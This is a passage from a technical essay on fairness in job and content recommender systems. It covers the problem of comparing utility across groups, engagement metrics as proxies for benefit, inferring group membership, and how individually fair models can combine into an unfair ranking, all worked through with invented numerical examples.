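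One is to scale each group's weights so that they sum to one. The majority's weights become 0.25 and 0.75, and the minority's about 0.11 and 0.89. With the fashionable company, the majority now scores 0.090 and the minority 0.051, so the minority looks worse off instead of better off. But the minority scores only 0.067 even with its favourite, the payroll job, while the majority scores 0.075 with that job, its second choice. Applications are rarer than clicks, so a group that cares mostly about applications will score low however well the site serves it. Setting every group's weight on clicks to 1, as in the table, favours such a group instead, and neither convention is more correct than the other.

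Another option is to express utility as a share of the best the group could get. The majority gets 100 percent from the fashionable company and 83 percent from the payroll job; the minority gets 77 and 100 percent. Doubling the weights no longer matters, because the factor cancels. Researchers often normalise utility in this way or a similar one. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024) normalises before looking for the lowest utility, partly because an item that everyone values very little would otherwise have to be recommended to everyone before its utility matched that of other items.

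A group can get 100 percent of the utility available to it and still get very little. If a job site has hardly any good postings for the minority, showing them the best available counts as perfect service. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* cites a related objection by the philosopher Daniel Hausman to measuring a person's welfare on a scale from their worst option to their best. On that scale, a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar would count as equally well off when each gets their favourite. Likewise, job seekers who have learned to expect little would seem well served by postings that others would refuse.

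A third option is to compare each group with its own baseline. Switching from the fashionable company to the payroll job lowers the majority's utility by 17 percent and raises the minority's by 30 percent, whatever multiple the platform applies to each group's utilities. The signs of these changes are dependable, but the sizes are less so, because they depend on what the site records. If each minority member also receives a steady benefit of 0.5 that the site does not record, the true gain is 0.14 on a base of 0.96, or 15 percent. A percentage change also does not show whether the baseline was fair.

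In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) explain that a genuine comparison of utilities requires a common unit. This unit is a change that adds the same amount to everyone's utility from any starting point and is defined without reference to anyone's preferences. If $\varphi_t(x)$ is situation $x$ with $t$ units added, then $u(\varphi_t(x)) = u(x) + t$ must hold for every person's utility $u$. A job site might try to use confirmed hires as the unit, scaling every group's weights so that one hire is worth 1. It would then have to accept that a hire matters as much to an employed person looking for a better job as to a person about to lose their home.

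More than one common unit may fit people's preferences, and the choice of unit affects the result. For choices involving risk, Caradonna and Raines show that one kind of unit leads to adding up people's utilities, with weights that depend on the exact unit. One version of this kind gives everyone a scale of the same length from worst outcome to best. Another kind of unit leads to multiplying the utilities, each measured from the worst outcome. Choosing between them requires an economic or moral argument. Money isn't automatically a common unit either. In one of their examples, two taxes raise the same revenue from three households. Adding up welfare in money terms favours one tax, but adding it up in a valid common unit favours the other.

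### What each fairness rule has to compare

The no-loss condition avoids most of this. It requires

$$U_g(\alpha) \ge U_g(\alpha^0) \quad \text{for every group } g$$

where $\alpha^0$ is the baseline setting. Multiplying a group's preference weights by any positive number multiplies both sides, so the answer stays the same. If the site now shows the fashionable company, the condition rules out a switch to the payroll job for everyone, because the majority would lose. Other rules need more:

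| Rule | What it must compare between groups |
|---|---|
| No group falls below its baseline | Nothing |
| Raise the average over all users | The sizes of gains and losses |
| Raise the utility of the worst-off group | Levels of utility |
| Reduce inequality, as measured by DER | Levels of utility, with a common zero |

The second and third rows follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of which welfare rules need which comparisons. DER, LinkedIn's inequality index, needs a common zero because it uses each group's share of the total. Doubling every group's figure leaves DER unchanged, but if two groups are equal and only one figure doubles, DER rises from 0 to 0.11.

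Because the no-loss condition doesn't compare utility between groups, it often can't decide between settings. If one setting gives the whole gain to the majority and another splits it, both meet the condition, and choosing between them requires a rule for dividing gains. The condition also lets a tiny loss to one group block a huge gain to another. Objecting that the gain outweighs the loss requires measuring both groups' utility on the same scale.

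### Whether engagement measures benefit

Comparing a group with itself solves the problem of units, but it still requires a measure that rises when the group is better off. Clicks and visits may not do so, and they may be less reliable for some groups than for others.

*Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) explains how a common measure of search quality can misstate a group's satisfaction. The measure counts a click as successful if the person stays on the page for more than 30 seconds. Slow readers stay longer whether or not the page helped them, so if older people read more slowly, the measure overstates their satisfaction.

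The researchers audited Microsoft's search engine Bing with data on 4 million users. Older users appeared better served on all four measures. But they also searched for different things, and more often just wanted to reach a particular website, which is an easy request to satisfy. The researchers then compared people who had typed the same query, seen the same results and apparently wanted the same page. Most of the difference disappeared, though older users still seemed slightly more satisfied. This comparison used only 1.2 million of the original 32 million page views, so it provides little evidence about the unusual searches on which groups may differ most.

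A constant distortion does not invalidate a comparison with the group's own baseline. If slow reading inflates older users' figures by 20 percent both before and after a system change, the figures still show correctly whether those users gained or lost. The comparison can mislead if the change alters how the measure relates to the benefit, for example by ranking long-winded pages higher.

Counting visits can also mislead because a group may use a system little when it gets little from it, as *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) points out. A platform that reads low use as low interest would then treat a result of its poor service as a reason to continue it. Counting hires leaves out how good the jobs are. Even a careful study of value may measure only engagement. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) measures how much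 engagement Netflix's recommendations add, and notes that its model concerns people's choices rather than their welfare, although higher retention should reflect greater welfare.

These difficulties stem from a gap between revealed preferences, which researchers infer from behaviour, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants put together a feed for an imaginary person and found it better and more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. The researchers chose people who showed the gap, so the study helps explain it but cannot show how common it is.

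Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company asked random viewers how well a video matched their interests. Its earlier rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3 percent, meaning that viewers confirmed fewer than half of the matches. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2 percent. In a test with over 10 million users, adding this model to the ranking raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent.

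Satisfaction and engagement can therefore rise together. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports the same pattern on another video service. But the relationship varies. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds in ways meant to benefit society. Overall, time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X. More time on a site doesn't reliably show whether a change was good or bad. None of these overall results shows whether every group benefited, and Meta lists people with sparse histories among those it still needs to serve better.

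Platforms can also treat a stated preference as one more outcome to predict. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a model that estimates how likely a viewer is to tap "Interested" if given the option. Stated preferences have problems of their own, however:

- People use rating scales differently. *Less Can Be More* (2023) notes that some give five stars to things they enjoy and others three, which brings back the problem of units. Subtracting each person's average rating removes the difference in habits, but it also hides the fact that some people really are less satisfied.
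- Dissatisfied people leave before anyone can ask them. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) calculates that a true satisfaction rate of 60 percent can appear as 68 percent. This happens if, say, all 60 satisfied users out of 100 come back but only 28 of the 40 dissatisfied ones do. In a group where only 16 of the 40 came back, the survey would show 79 percent. The group that gives up most readily would look the happiest.
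- People may answer strategically. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that they may misreport what they want in order to get better recommendations.

Some benefits are never recorded, such as whether a job seeker agrees with a company's mission, an example from Hsu and colleagues. If one group cares more about such things, leaving them out of the ranking hurts that group more. It can also make a recommendation appear to meet the no-loss condition when the group has lost. Suppose the payroll job raises the minority's recorded utility from 0.46 to 0.60, but its rigid hours lower its members' utility by 0.20, which no model records. The recorded gain of 0.14 meets the condition, but the group is worse off overall. Hsu and colleagues recommend user research, analysed separately for each group, to find out what the recorded outcomes miss.

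### Who belongs to each group

A platform also needs to know who is in each group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6 percent of its US members, who volunteered it in a survey. People who volunteer may differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of group differences right, but could not reliably estimate their size.

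It now relies mainly on probabilities. For each member, it takes the racial make-up of people with the same surname in the 2010 census, and adjusts it by how likely members of each group are to live in that person's area. It combines these estimates with the survey answers, some of which it randomly alters to protect privacy. The estimated average for group $g$ is then

$$\hat{\mu}_g = \frac{\sum_i P_i(g)\, v_i}{\sum_i P_i(g)}$$

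where $P_i(g)$ is the probability that person $i$ belongs to the group and $v_i$ is that person's outcome. Everyone counts partly towards every group. Encryption keeps the team that holds the probabilities from seeing individual outcomes, and LinkedIn deletes the individual data afterwards.

This mixing can hide a group's loss even when the probabilities are correct. Return to the site where the majority gains 0.5 and the minority, 20 percent of users, loses 0.8. Let a fifth of users have surnames and addresses that give them a 60 percent chance of belonging to the minority, and the rest a 10 percent chance. If surname and address have no other connection to the outcome, the first set of users loses 0.28 on average and the second gains 0.37. The formula then gives

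$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6 \times (-0.28) + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.37}{0.2} = -0.02$$

A loss of 0.8 has shrunk to 0.02. Adding more users would not correct the error, because it comes from the mixing rather than from chance. If where people live affects their outcomes in other ways, the error could also go in the opposite direction.

The probabilities may also be wrong. The method assumes that surname and location are unrelated within a racial group, which Osoba and colleagues think is probably false. They say the method still needs to be calibrated for LinkedIn's members. LinkedIn also counts a difference as evidence of bias only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, a test that can miss real differences.

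Removing doubtful labels creates another distortion. The Bing audit discarded users whose stated age or gender did not match a prediction from their search history. This may have removed not only false entries but also people who search differently from most of their group.

Activity and network size are easier to observe. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Vassøy and Langseth, 2023) nevertheless excludes groups based on the number of interactions, because an older line of research on users with little data already covers them. LinkedIn's results for poorly connected and dormant members are a reason to include such groups in a fairness check. But the platform has to decide who belongs to each group before the change. If the change brings back the keenest dormant members and the platform then measures only those who are still dormant, the group's average falls even if nobody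 is worse off.

Grouping people by one characteristic at a time can also hide losses among people who have a particular combination of characteristics. Ekstrand and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on this problem, known as intersectionality, with the example of Black women denied promotions that both Black men and white women receive. Checking every combination produces many small, overlapping groups, which require more data and special algorithms.

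People within a group will want different things, however finely a platform divides its users. The minority's weight of 8 on applications could be an average of 10 for three quarters of its members and 2 for the rest. Moving from the fashionable company to the payroll job then raises utility from 0.50 to 0.72 for the three quarters and lowers it from 0.34 to 0.24 for the rest. The group's average rises from 0.46 to 0.60, so the change passes the no-loss condition even though a quarter of the members lose. Calculating that average also requires assuming that a click is worth the same to every member, so the problem of units arises within the group too. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* avoids group labels by looking at the worst-off individual, but that requires comparing every person with every other, and most people leave too few clicks and applications for a reliable estimate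 of their own utility.

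## Why models that are each fair can make an unfair system

To measure group utility, a platform must find out what each group values. Testing a scoring model is easier because it requires only the model's predictions, the outcomes that followed, and group labels. Hsu and colleagues observe that fairness research and audits have focused overwhelmingly on scoring models. Whether a system is fair when its models pass these tests depends on how it combines their predictions and whether the groups want the same things.

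### Tests of a single model

A model is calibrated if its predictions match what happens. Of all the cases to which it gives a 10 percent chance of an application, 10 percent should end in one. As a fairness test, calibration must hold within every group:

$$E[\,Y \mid S = s,\; G = g\,] = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and group } g$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $S$ is the model's score and $G$ is the person's group. If women with a score of 0.10 apply 14 percent of the time and men with that score apply 10 percent of the time, the model underestimates how likely those women are to apply.

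Predictive parity asks for less. The same score must go with the same rate of outcomes in every group, but the rate need not equal the score:

$$E[\,Y \mid S = s,\; G = 1\,] = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\; G = 0\,]$$

If a score of 0.10 goes with a 14 percent application rate among both women and men, the model has predictive parity, although it is badly calibrated. DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* that a model also passes this test if no score occurs in both groups, because there is nothing to compare. For example, a lender's model that gives every man a default risk below one half and every woman a risk above it would pass whatever the real default rates are. They therefore also require higher scores to go with higher outcome rates across groups.

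A test of equal ranking accuracy compares the AUC between groups. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen case that ended in an application a higher score than a randomly chosen case that did not. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can pass this test and fail the others. If an engineer halved every woman's scores, the order among women and their AUC would stay the same, but the model would no longer be calibrated for them.

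Very active users can distort any of these tests. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups with 50,000 records each. Adding ten people with 1,000 records each reversed the apparent direction of the bias. Weighting each person equally, instead of each record, restored the true pattern.

### How fair scores combine into an unfair ranking

Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, a paper from Google, illustrate the problem with four books. A bookshop multiplies the predicted chance that a reader clicks on a book by the rating it expects from a reader who clicked:

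| | Non-white author, book 1 | Non-white author, book 2 | White author, book 1 | White author, book 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating score | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Suppose readers look only at the top two places. Ranking by clicks alone puts one book by a white author and one by a non-white author in those places, and so does ranking by ratings alone. Ranking by the product of the two scores puts two books by white authors there. The books by non-white authors each have one high score and one low score, while those by white authors have two middling scores, which give a higher product. Testing each score separately can't reveal this, because it doesn't show how the two scores are paired for each book.

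A weighted sum has the same weakness, though not with these exact numbers, because every book's scores add up to 0.5. Raising the two scores of 0.3 to 0.35 would leave each single-score ranking unchanged, but the sums would then be 0.50 for the non-white authors and 0.55 for the white authors.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that combining fair models can produce an unfair system. In their main example, an employer and a household-goods shop compete for one advertising slot on a page, and the shop wins if both bid. Each bids fairly, meaning that it is equally likely to bid for viewers who are alike for its purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employer bids for Anna and Ben with probability 0.5 each, because they are equally qualified. The shop bids for Anna with probability 0.8 and for Ben with probability 0.2, because Anna buys more household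 goods. Anna then sees the job ad with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and Ben with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

Changing who wins ties does not solve the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for any two purposes on which people differ, some pair of fair bidding rules gives an unfair result under any tie-breaking rule. Their remedy is to draw one advertiser at random, using the same odds for every user, and let only that advertiser decide whether to bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be drawn, Anna and Ben each have a 25 percent chance of seeing the job ad. But the slot stays empty more often, rising from 10 to 35 percent of the time for Anna.

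Unfair models can also combine into a fair system. Wang and colleagues note that if two models are equally biased in opposite directions, correcting only one makes the final ranking less fair. Auditing each model separately therefore can't show whether the system is fair.

### When correcting every model is enough

All these examples are constructed to fail. Wang and colleagues also looked for conditions under which fairness carries over from the models to the system. Suppose the top half of a ranking gets all the attention, so that a score treats two equally large groups of items alike if their median scores are equal. Taking logarithms turns a product of scores into a sum. Let $V_A$ and $W_A$ be the two models' log scores for the items in group A, and $V_B$ and $W_B$ those for group B. If each of these, and each group's sum, is distributed symmetrically around its middle, then every median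 equals the corresponding mean. Means always add up, so

$$\text{med}(V_A + W_A) = \text{med}(V_A) + \text{med}(W_A) = \text{med}(V_B) + \text{med}(W_B) = \text{med}(V_B + W_B)$$

The middle step is the assumption that each model is fair by itself.

Their theorem about ranking accuracy is less useful. It concerns pairs of items, one from each group, of which the viewer clicked only one. The system is fair if it is equally likely to rank the clicked item higher whichever group that item comes from. The theorem requires the combined accuracy to equal the sum of the two models' accuracies, which is impossible if both do better than guessing. Two models that are each right about 60 percent of pairs would need a combined accuracy of 120 percent. The idea behind the theorem is still sound, because if both models put every pair in the same order, the product of their scores does too, and any equality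 between the groups remains.

The practical evidence is stronger. Wang and colleagues examined a large recommender in live use that multiplied three predictions, one of clicks and two of satisfaction. It ranked the clicked item higher in 74 percent of pairs when that item came from one group and in 59 percent when it came from the other, a gap of 0.155. They first simulated corrected models by adjusting recorded scores until each model's own gap was exactly zero. Then they retrained the real models with a penalty for treating the groups differently:

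| Models corrected | Gap in the simulation | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | |
| Clicks | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| First satisfaction model | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Second satisfaction model | 0.121 | 0.067 |
| All three | 0.022 | 0.013 |

The retrained models used slightly different data, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Correcting one model left much of the gap, while correcting all three removed most of it, even though the teams could work separately. Three models that each had no gap still produced a small gap when combined.

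The three predictions were mostly correlated, which helps fairness carry over from the individual models to the system. In tests on artificial data with two independent scores, correcting both raised the disadvantaged group's share of exposure from 24 to 52 percent, close to the fair share of 50. When that group's items tended to score high on one model and low on the other, the same correction raised its share only from 23 to 37 percent. With a lighter correction, which gave both groups' scores the same average and spread, correcting one model brought the group's share to 38 or 42 percent, depending on the model, but correcting both brought it to only 31 percent.

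Narrowing the gap can also reduce accuracy where it was higher. One simulated correction in the live system reduced the gap to 0.024 by raising the lower accuracy from 59 to 68 percent and lowering the higher one from 74 to 65 percent.

Atwood, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification*, studied moderation systems that hide a comment if any of several classifiers flags it. Classifiers that are each fair can make such a system unfair if their errors overlap more in one group than in another. Suppose two classifiers each flag 10 percent of the harmless comments from group A and 10 percent of those from group B. If they flag the same comments in group A but different ones in group B, the system hides 10 percent of group A's harmless comments and 20 percent of group B's.

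On a public set of online comments, correcting the separate classifiers nevertheless produced more accurate decisions, at any given level of fairness, than training one model on the final decision. Atwood and colleagues also adjusted each classifier using only comments that broke no rule, since the whole system should leave those alone. In a real policy filter, this cut the ratio of a minority group's false-alarm rate to the comparison rate by 35 percent for one group and 17 percent for another, while a summary measure of the classifiers' precision and recall fell by 4 percent. They offer no general guarantee that correcting the separate classifiers will be enough.

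DiCiccio and colleagues do have a guarantee, for calibration. Separately calibrated models may add up to a badly calibrated total if one model's score carries information about another model's errors. For instance, people with high click scores might apply more often than the application model predicts. The remedy is to calibrate each model given all the scores together:

$$E[\,Y_k \mid S_1 = s_1, \dots, S_K = s_K,\; G = g\,] = s_k \quad \text{for every outcome } k$$

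The weighted sum is then also calibrated for every group, whatever the serving weights. This is useful on a platform that keeps changing its weights, but it takes a lot of data when there are many models.

Most of these results concern fairness to the items or people that a system ranks. Wang and colleagues and Atwood and colleagues measured how systems treated items and comments, not how much viewers benefited. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), a thesis covering more than 29 fairness measures, notes that few studies evaluate recommender fairness online, in live systems. Calibration also cannot remove one difficulty for viewers, because even a calibrated total weights outcomes in the proportions the platform has chosen, and a group of viewers may value them in quite different proportions.

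### Two ads and perfect predictions

Suppose a job site can show one of two ads, A or B. All its users have the same features and respond in the same way, and its models predict their behaviour perfectly. The majority has preference weights of 0.8 for a click and 0.2 for an application, while the minority has weights of 0.2 for a click and 0.8 for an application.

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.6 | 0.3 |
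| Chance of an application | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Utility to the majority | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Utility to the minority | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Let $w$ be the serving weight on clicks and $1 - w$ the weight on applications. Ad A's total is $0.6w + 0.1(1 - w) = 0.1 + 0.5w$, and ad B's is always 0.3. The site therefore shows everyone ad A if $w$ is above 0.4 and ad B if it is below. With 80 percent of users in the majority, average utility is 0.44 with ad A and 0.30 with ad B, so a team that tunes for the average will choose ad A.

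Both models pass every test. They are calibrated for both groups, have predictive parity, and rank equally well for everyone. More training data or a larger model would not help, because there are no errors left to correct. Yet no single set of weights gives both groups the ad they prefer, and any switch between the ads hurts one of them. (Giving each group its own weights would satisfy both, but runs into the legal problem of disparate treatment.)

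The majority prefers ad A and the minority prefers ad B no matter how the site scales their utilities, so rescaling cannot remove the conflict.

In experiments based on the same idea, Hsu and colleagues used four datasets, each split 80/20 between two groups. They started with models whose AUCs differed between the groups by less than 0.02, so unequal accuracy could explain little of any gap in utility. Then they simulated different preferences.

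### Splitting the gap into three parts

On a real site, groups also differ in their features, such as the industries they work in. Hsu and colleagues separate this from differences between people with the same features. They compare both groups with an artificial population, $S$, made up of the kinds of people found in both. Its share of people with features $x$ is proportional to

$$\frac{p_1(x)\, p_0(x)}{p_1(x) + p_0(x)}$$

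where $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ are the shares of such people in the advantaged group (1) and the disadvantaged group (0). A kind of person who is rare in either group counts for little. The gap in utility then splits into three parts:

$$E_1[U_1] - E_0[U_0] = \underbrace{E_1[U_1] - E_S[U_1]}_{\text{features common in group 1}} + \underbrace{E_S[U_1 - U_0]}_{\text{same features}} + \underbrace{E_S[U_0] - E_0[U_0]}_{\text{features common in group 0}}$$

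$E_1$, $E_0$ and $E_S$ are averages over people with the features of group 1, group 0 and the artificial population. Take an invented site with only engineers and nurses:

| | Engineers | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Share of group 0 | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the artificial population | 50% | 50% |
| Utility in group 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Utility in group 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

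Group 1 averages 0.48 and group 0 averages 0.24, a gap of 0.24. Of this gap, 0.03 arises because group 1 has more engineers, whom the site serves better, and 0.06 because group 0 has more nurses, whom it serves worse. The remaining 0.15 is the gap between people in the same profession. Better recommendations for nurses would reduce the 0.06, but reducing the 0.15 requires changing what the site shows to users it cannot distinguish.

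For people with the same features, the gap takes a simple form. The system shows them the same item, and under Hsu and colleagues' definition of utility only their preference weights differ, so the middle part equals

$$\sum_{k} \bigl(\alpha_k^*(1) - \alpha_k^*(0)\bigr)\, E_S\bigl[Y_k^{\hat{j}}\bigr]$$

Prediction errors affect this formula only by changing which item the system chooses. If both groups had the same preferences, the middle part would be zero however bad the models were. If a model worked poorly for one group's typical members, the effect would appear in the outer parts instead.

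The problem of units also limits the split, since doubling group 1's preference weights would raise the middle part from 0.15 to 0.60. Another limit arises where the groups barely overlap, because the artificial population then consists of people who are unusual in at least one of them.

### A bound that barely depends on the weights

Hsu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the middle part. With serving weights $\alpha_k$, it is at most

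$$\sum_k E_S\Bigl[\, |\alpha_k^*(1) - \alpha_k^*(0)| \cdot |Y_k^{\hat{j}} - f_k| \;+\; |\alpha_k - \alpha_k^*(0)| \cdot f_k \;+\; |\alpha_k - \alpha_k^*(1)| \cdot f_k \Bigr]$$

where $f_k$ is the prediction for the item shown. The term with $|Y_k^{\hat{j}} - f_k|$ measures prediction error, multiplied by how much the groups' preferences differ. The other two measure how far the serving weights are from each group's preferences. Hsu and colleagues conclude that accurate models are crucial but can't close the gap alone, because badly chosen serving weights also contribute to it.

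The bound is correct but is little help in choosing weights. In the two-ad example, the groups' preference weights on clicks are 0.8 and 0.2. A serving weight of 0.5 is 0.3 away from each, while a serving weight of 0.3 is 0.5 away from the first and 0.1 from the second. The distances add up to 0.6 for any serving weight between the two preferences, and the same is true of the weights on applications. Moving the weights within this range therefore affects the bound only if it changes which ad the site shows.

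Even then, the bound can rank two ads in the wrong order. The two preference terms add up to 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.42 for ad A and 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.36 for ad B, while the true gaps are 0.30 and 0. The error term is also above zero, although the predictions are perfect, because each prediction is a probability and a person either clicks or doesn't. For an outcome with probability $p$, the average distance between the prediction and the outcome is $2p(1-p)$. Adding the error term raises the bound to 0.82 for ad A and 0.86 for ad B, so the ad with no gap has the higher bound.

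The bound is loose because it adds up absolute differences that can cancel. With ad B, the majority gains 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 more than the minority from clicks and 0.18 less from applications. The exact formula is shorter and correctly gives zero. To choose weights, a platform has to estimate each group's utility under different settings, and Hsu and colleagues propose a search procedure for doing this.

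### Good items that never reach the models

The weights matter only if the retrieval stage keeps both ads. If it keeps only ad A, the minority gets 0.20 under any weights. A team that lowered the weight on clicks to help the minority would then see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the weights do not matter to that group.

Retrieval could easily drop ad B, because engineers often judge this stage by its recall for a single outcome, such as the share it keeps of the items people would click, and ad A gets twice as many clicks. Hsu and colleagues add that a separate team may run retrieval, and that speed and memory largely shape its design. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021) reports that interactions between the retrieval and ranking stages significantly affected results in a variety of experiments, and *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language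 Models* (2025) ties the success of ranking models closely to the quality and coverage of the retrieved items.

Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, study the same problem for sellers. If retrieval passes on too few relevant products from small businesses, the set is "irrecoverably unfair", because the ranking stage can only order the products it receives. Their method takes the top-scored items from each group of sellers until there is enough statistical confidence that the expected number of relevant ones reaches a target. When the retrieval model is inaccurate for a group, or data on it are scarce, the method lets in more of that group's items. The extra items slow down ranking, which gives the platform a reason to improve the model. A version for viewers could require enough items that suit each group's preferences.

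Hsu and colleagues try to put a number on how much retrieval matters to viewers. They define the quality of retrieval as

$$Q = E\Bigl[\max_{j \in R(x)} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_k^j\Bigr]$$

the expected total of good outcomes for the best item retrieved. Their theorem assumes that everything after retrieval works perfectly for group 1. It states that if retrieval quality is higher by more than $\epsilon$ for group 1 than for the artificial population $S$, then the part of the utility gap due to features common in group 1 is at least $\epsilon$ times that group's smallest preference weight.

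This is false as stated, because $Q$ counts all outcomes equally while people do not. Suppose group 1 has preference weights of 1 for clicks and 0.1 for applications, and retrieval finds one item per person:

| | Item for people typical of group 1 | Item for the artificial population |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Chance of an application | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Retrieval quality | 1.4 | 1.2 |
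| Utility with weights 1 and 0.1 | 0.59 | 1.02 |

Retrieval quality is 0.2 higher for people typical of group 1, so the theorem implies an advantage of about 0.02 for them, but their utility is actually 0.43 lower. The proof is wrong because it finds an upper limit for each of the two utilities and subtracts one limit from the other. Knowing that one person earns at most 50,000 dollars and another at most 40,000 does not show that the first earns more.

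Using the group's own preference weights would fix the example, but $Q$ has another flaw. It is based on the best item after the outcomes are known, whereas the system must choose an item beforehand. Suppose retrieval finds 20 postings, and a person has an independent 10 percent chance of applying for each one if shown it. The chance that at least one would lead to an application is 88 percent, so $Q$ is 0.88 if only applications count. But the site can show only one posting, and the person has a 10 percent chance of applying for it. Retrieving a single posting with a 50 percent chance would be far better for the person, although $Q$ would be only 0.5. A sounder measure is the highest expected utility among the retrieved items, calculated with the group's own weights. If the models are accurate and the system also uses those weights, this measure equals the expected utility the group receives.

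The only part of the theorem that still holds is that later stages cannot show an item that retrieval has dropped. The scoring models' logs contain only retrieved items, so an audit has to sample items from outside the retrieved set.

### LinkedIn's division of responsibility

If no single model is at fault, it is unclear who should fix the problem. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company divided the work, summarised as "AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity". Engineers who build models are responsible for equal treatment. Product equity covers goals, policies and design, and aims at equitable outcomes.

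Equal treatment means different things for the people a recommender system ranks and the people who view its recommendations. For those being ranked, such as candidates in a recruiter's search, it means predictive parity, so that equally qualified people get similar scores. For viewers, it means a "standard quality of service", which requires that the models' performance and the product's metrics reach an absolute minimum in every group.

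The paper explains the division with a recruiter's search that returns 80 men and 20 women. If 20 percent of qualified people are women, accurate predictions will produce roughly this result. Raising the share of women means taking gender into account, which conflicts with treating everyone alike. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue that engineers should not have to settle this conflict, because they cannot know enough about how each product affects people. Measures aimed at equitable outcomes require user research and close oversight. Building them into a model is also risky, because the model may not be monitored, and both the model and the legal and social situation change. LinkedIn prefers visible product features, such as showing recruiters a notice that women are underrepresented in their search.

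The paper acknowledges that equal treatment may preserve existing inequalities and can even harm underrepresented groups. It describes equal treatment as a conscious choice that product measures are meant to complement. One proposal is to use a small share of sessions, such as 5 percent, to show people who may be qualified but for whom the models have too little data.

Their case study examined LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed", which suggests further profiles to someone looking at a member's profile. Its model underestimated how often recommending women would lead to new connections. Attempts to correct this without using gender removed only a small part of the gap. Adjusting the scores by gender eliminated it in offline tests and raised actions on recommended profiles by 2 percent in an A/B test. LinkedIn also checked whether greater visibility exposed women to unwanted contact. Women accepted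 23 percent of connection requests, up from 20 percent, and reported slightly fewer as unwanted, though they also replied to slightly fewer messages.

All of this concerns the people being recommended. LinkedIn found no gap between groups of viewers, and attributes this to the model not using any information about the viewer. That is weak reassurance because, as the two-ad example shows, a model that ignores who is looking can show everyone the same profiles and still suit one group much better than another.

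Under LinkedIn's division, the conflict between the two ads would mostly fall to product equity, because both models treat everyone equally and the serving weights reflect a decision about what the product is for. The minimum standard for viewers would reveal the minority's low utility only if the product metrics measured what the minority values and the minimum were above 0.20. Otherwise, the model team would see that its tests had passed, the retrieval team would see good recall, and a product team watching the average would see 0.44.

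*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that, for this reason, an analysis of bias must cover the whole system, including the people and procedures around the software. Hsu and colleagues want a central organisation to coordinate the system's design with fairness in mind, and each team to have incentives to care about the final result.

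## Whether each group should get its own weights

If groups want different things, the obvious solution is to give each group its own weights. When the job site from earlier shows everyone the fashionable company, the majority gets its favourite posting and the minority gets its second choice. Separate weights raise the minority's utility from 0.46 to 0.60 and leave the majority's at 0.36, so the two groups' interests no longer conflict.

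This always works if the predictions are accurate and the platform knows what each group values. The expected utility of showing item $j$ to a member of group $g$ with features $x$ is

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^*(g)\, E[\,Y_k^j \mid x\,] = \sum_k \alpha_k^*(g)\, f_k(x, z_j)$$

The two sides are equal because an accurate prediction $f_k$ is the expected outcome. When the serving weights equal the group's preference weights, the right-hand side is also the ranking score, so the highest-scoring item is the retrieved item with the highest utility, and no other weights can do better. The proof by Hsu and colleagues requires only calibration, meaning that the predictions are right on average among items with the same set of scores.

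The weights need not be exact. The payroll job ranks first whenever an application counts for more than 4.5 clicks, so a platform that sets the minority's ratio at 6 instead of 8 still makes the right choice. Prediction errors can do more damage, because a group that cares strongly about one outcome depends heavily on the model that predicts it. If the model gives the payroll job an application probability of 0.06 when the truth is 0.03, the platform still ranks that job first under the minority's own weights. But the job's true utility is 0.12 + 8 × 0.03 = 0.36, less than the 0.46 from the fashionable company.

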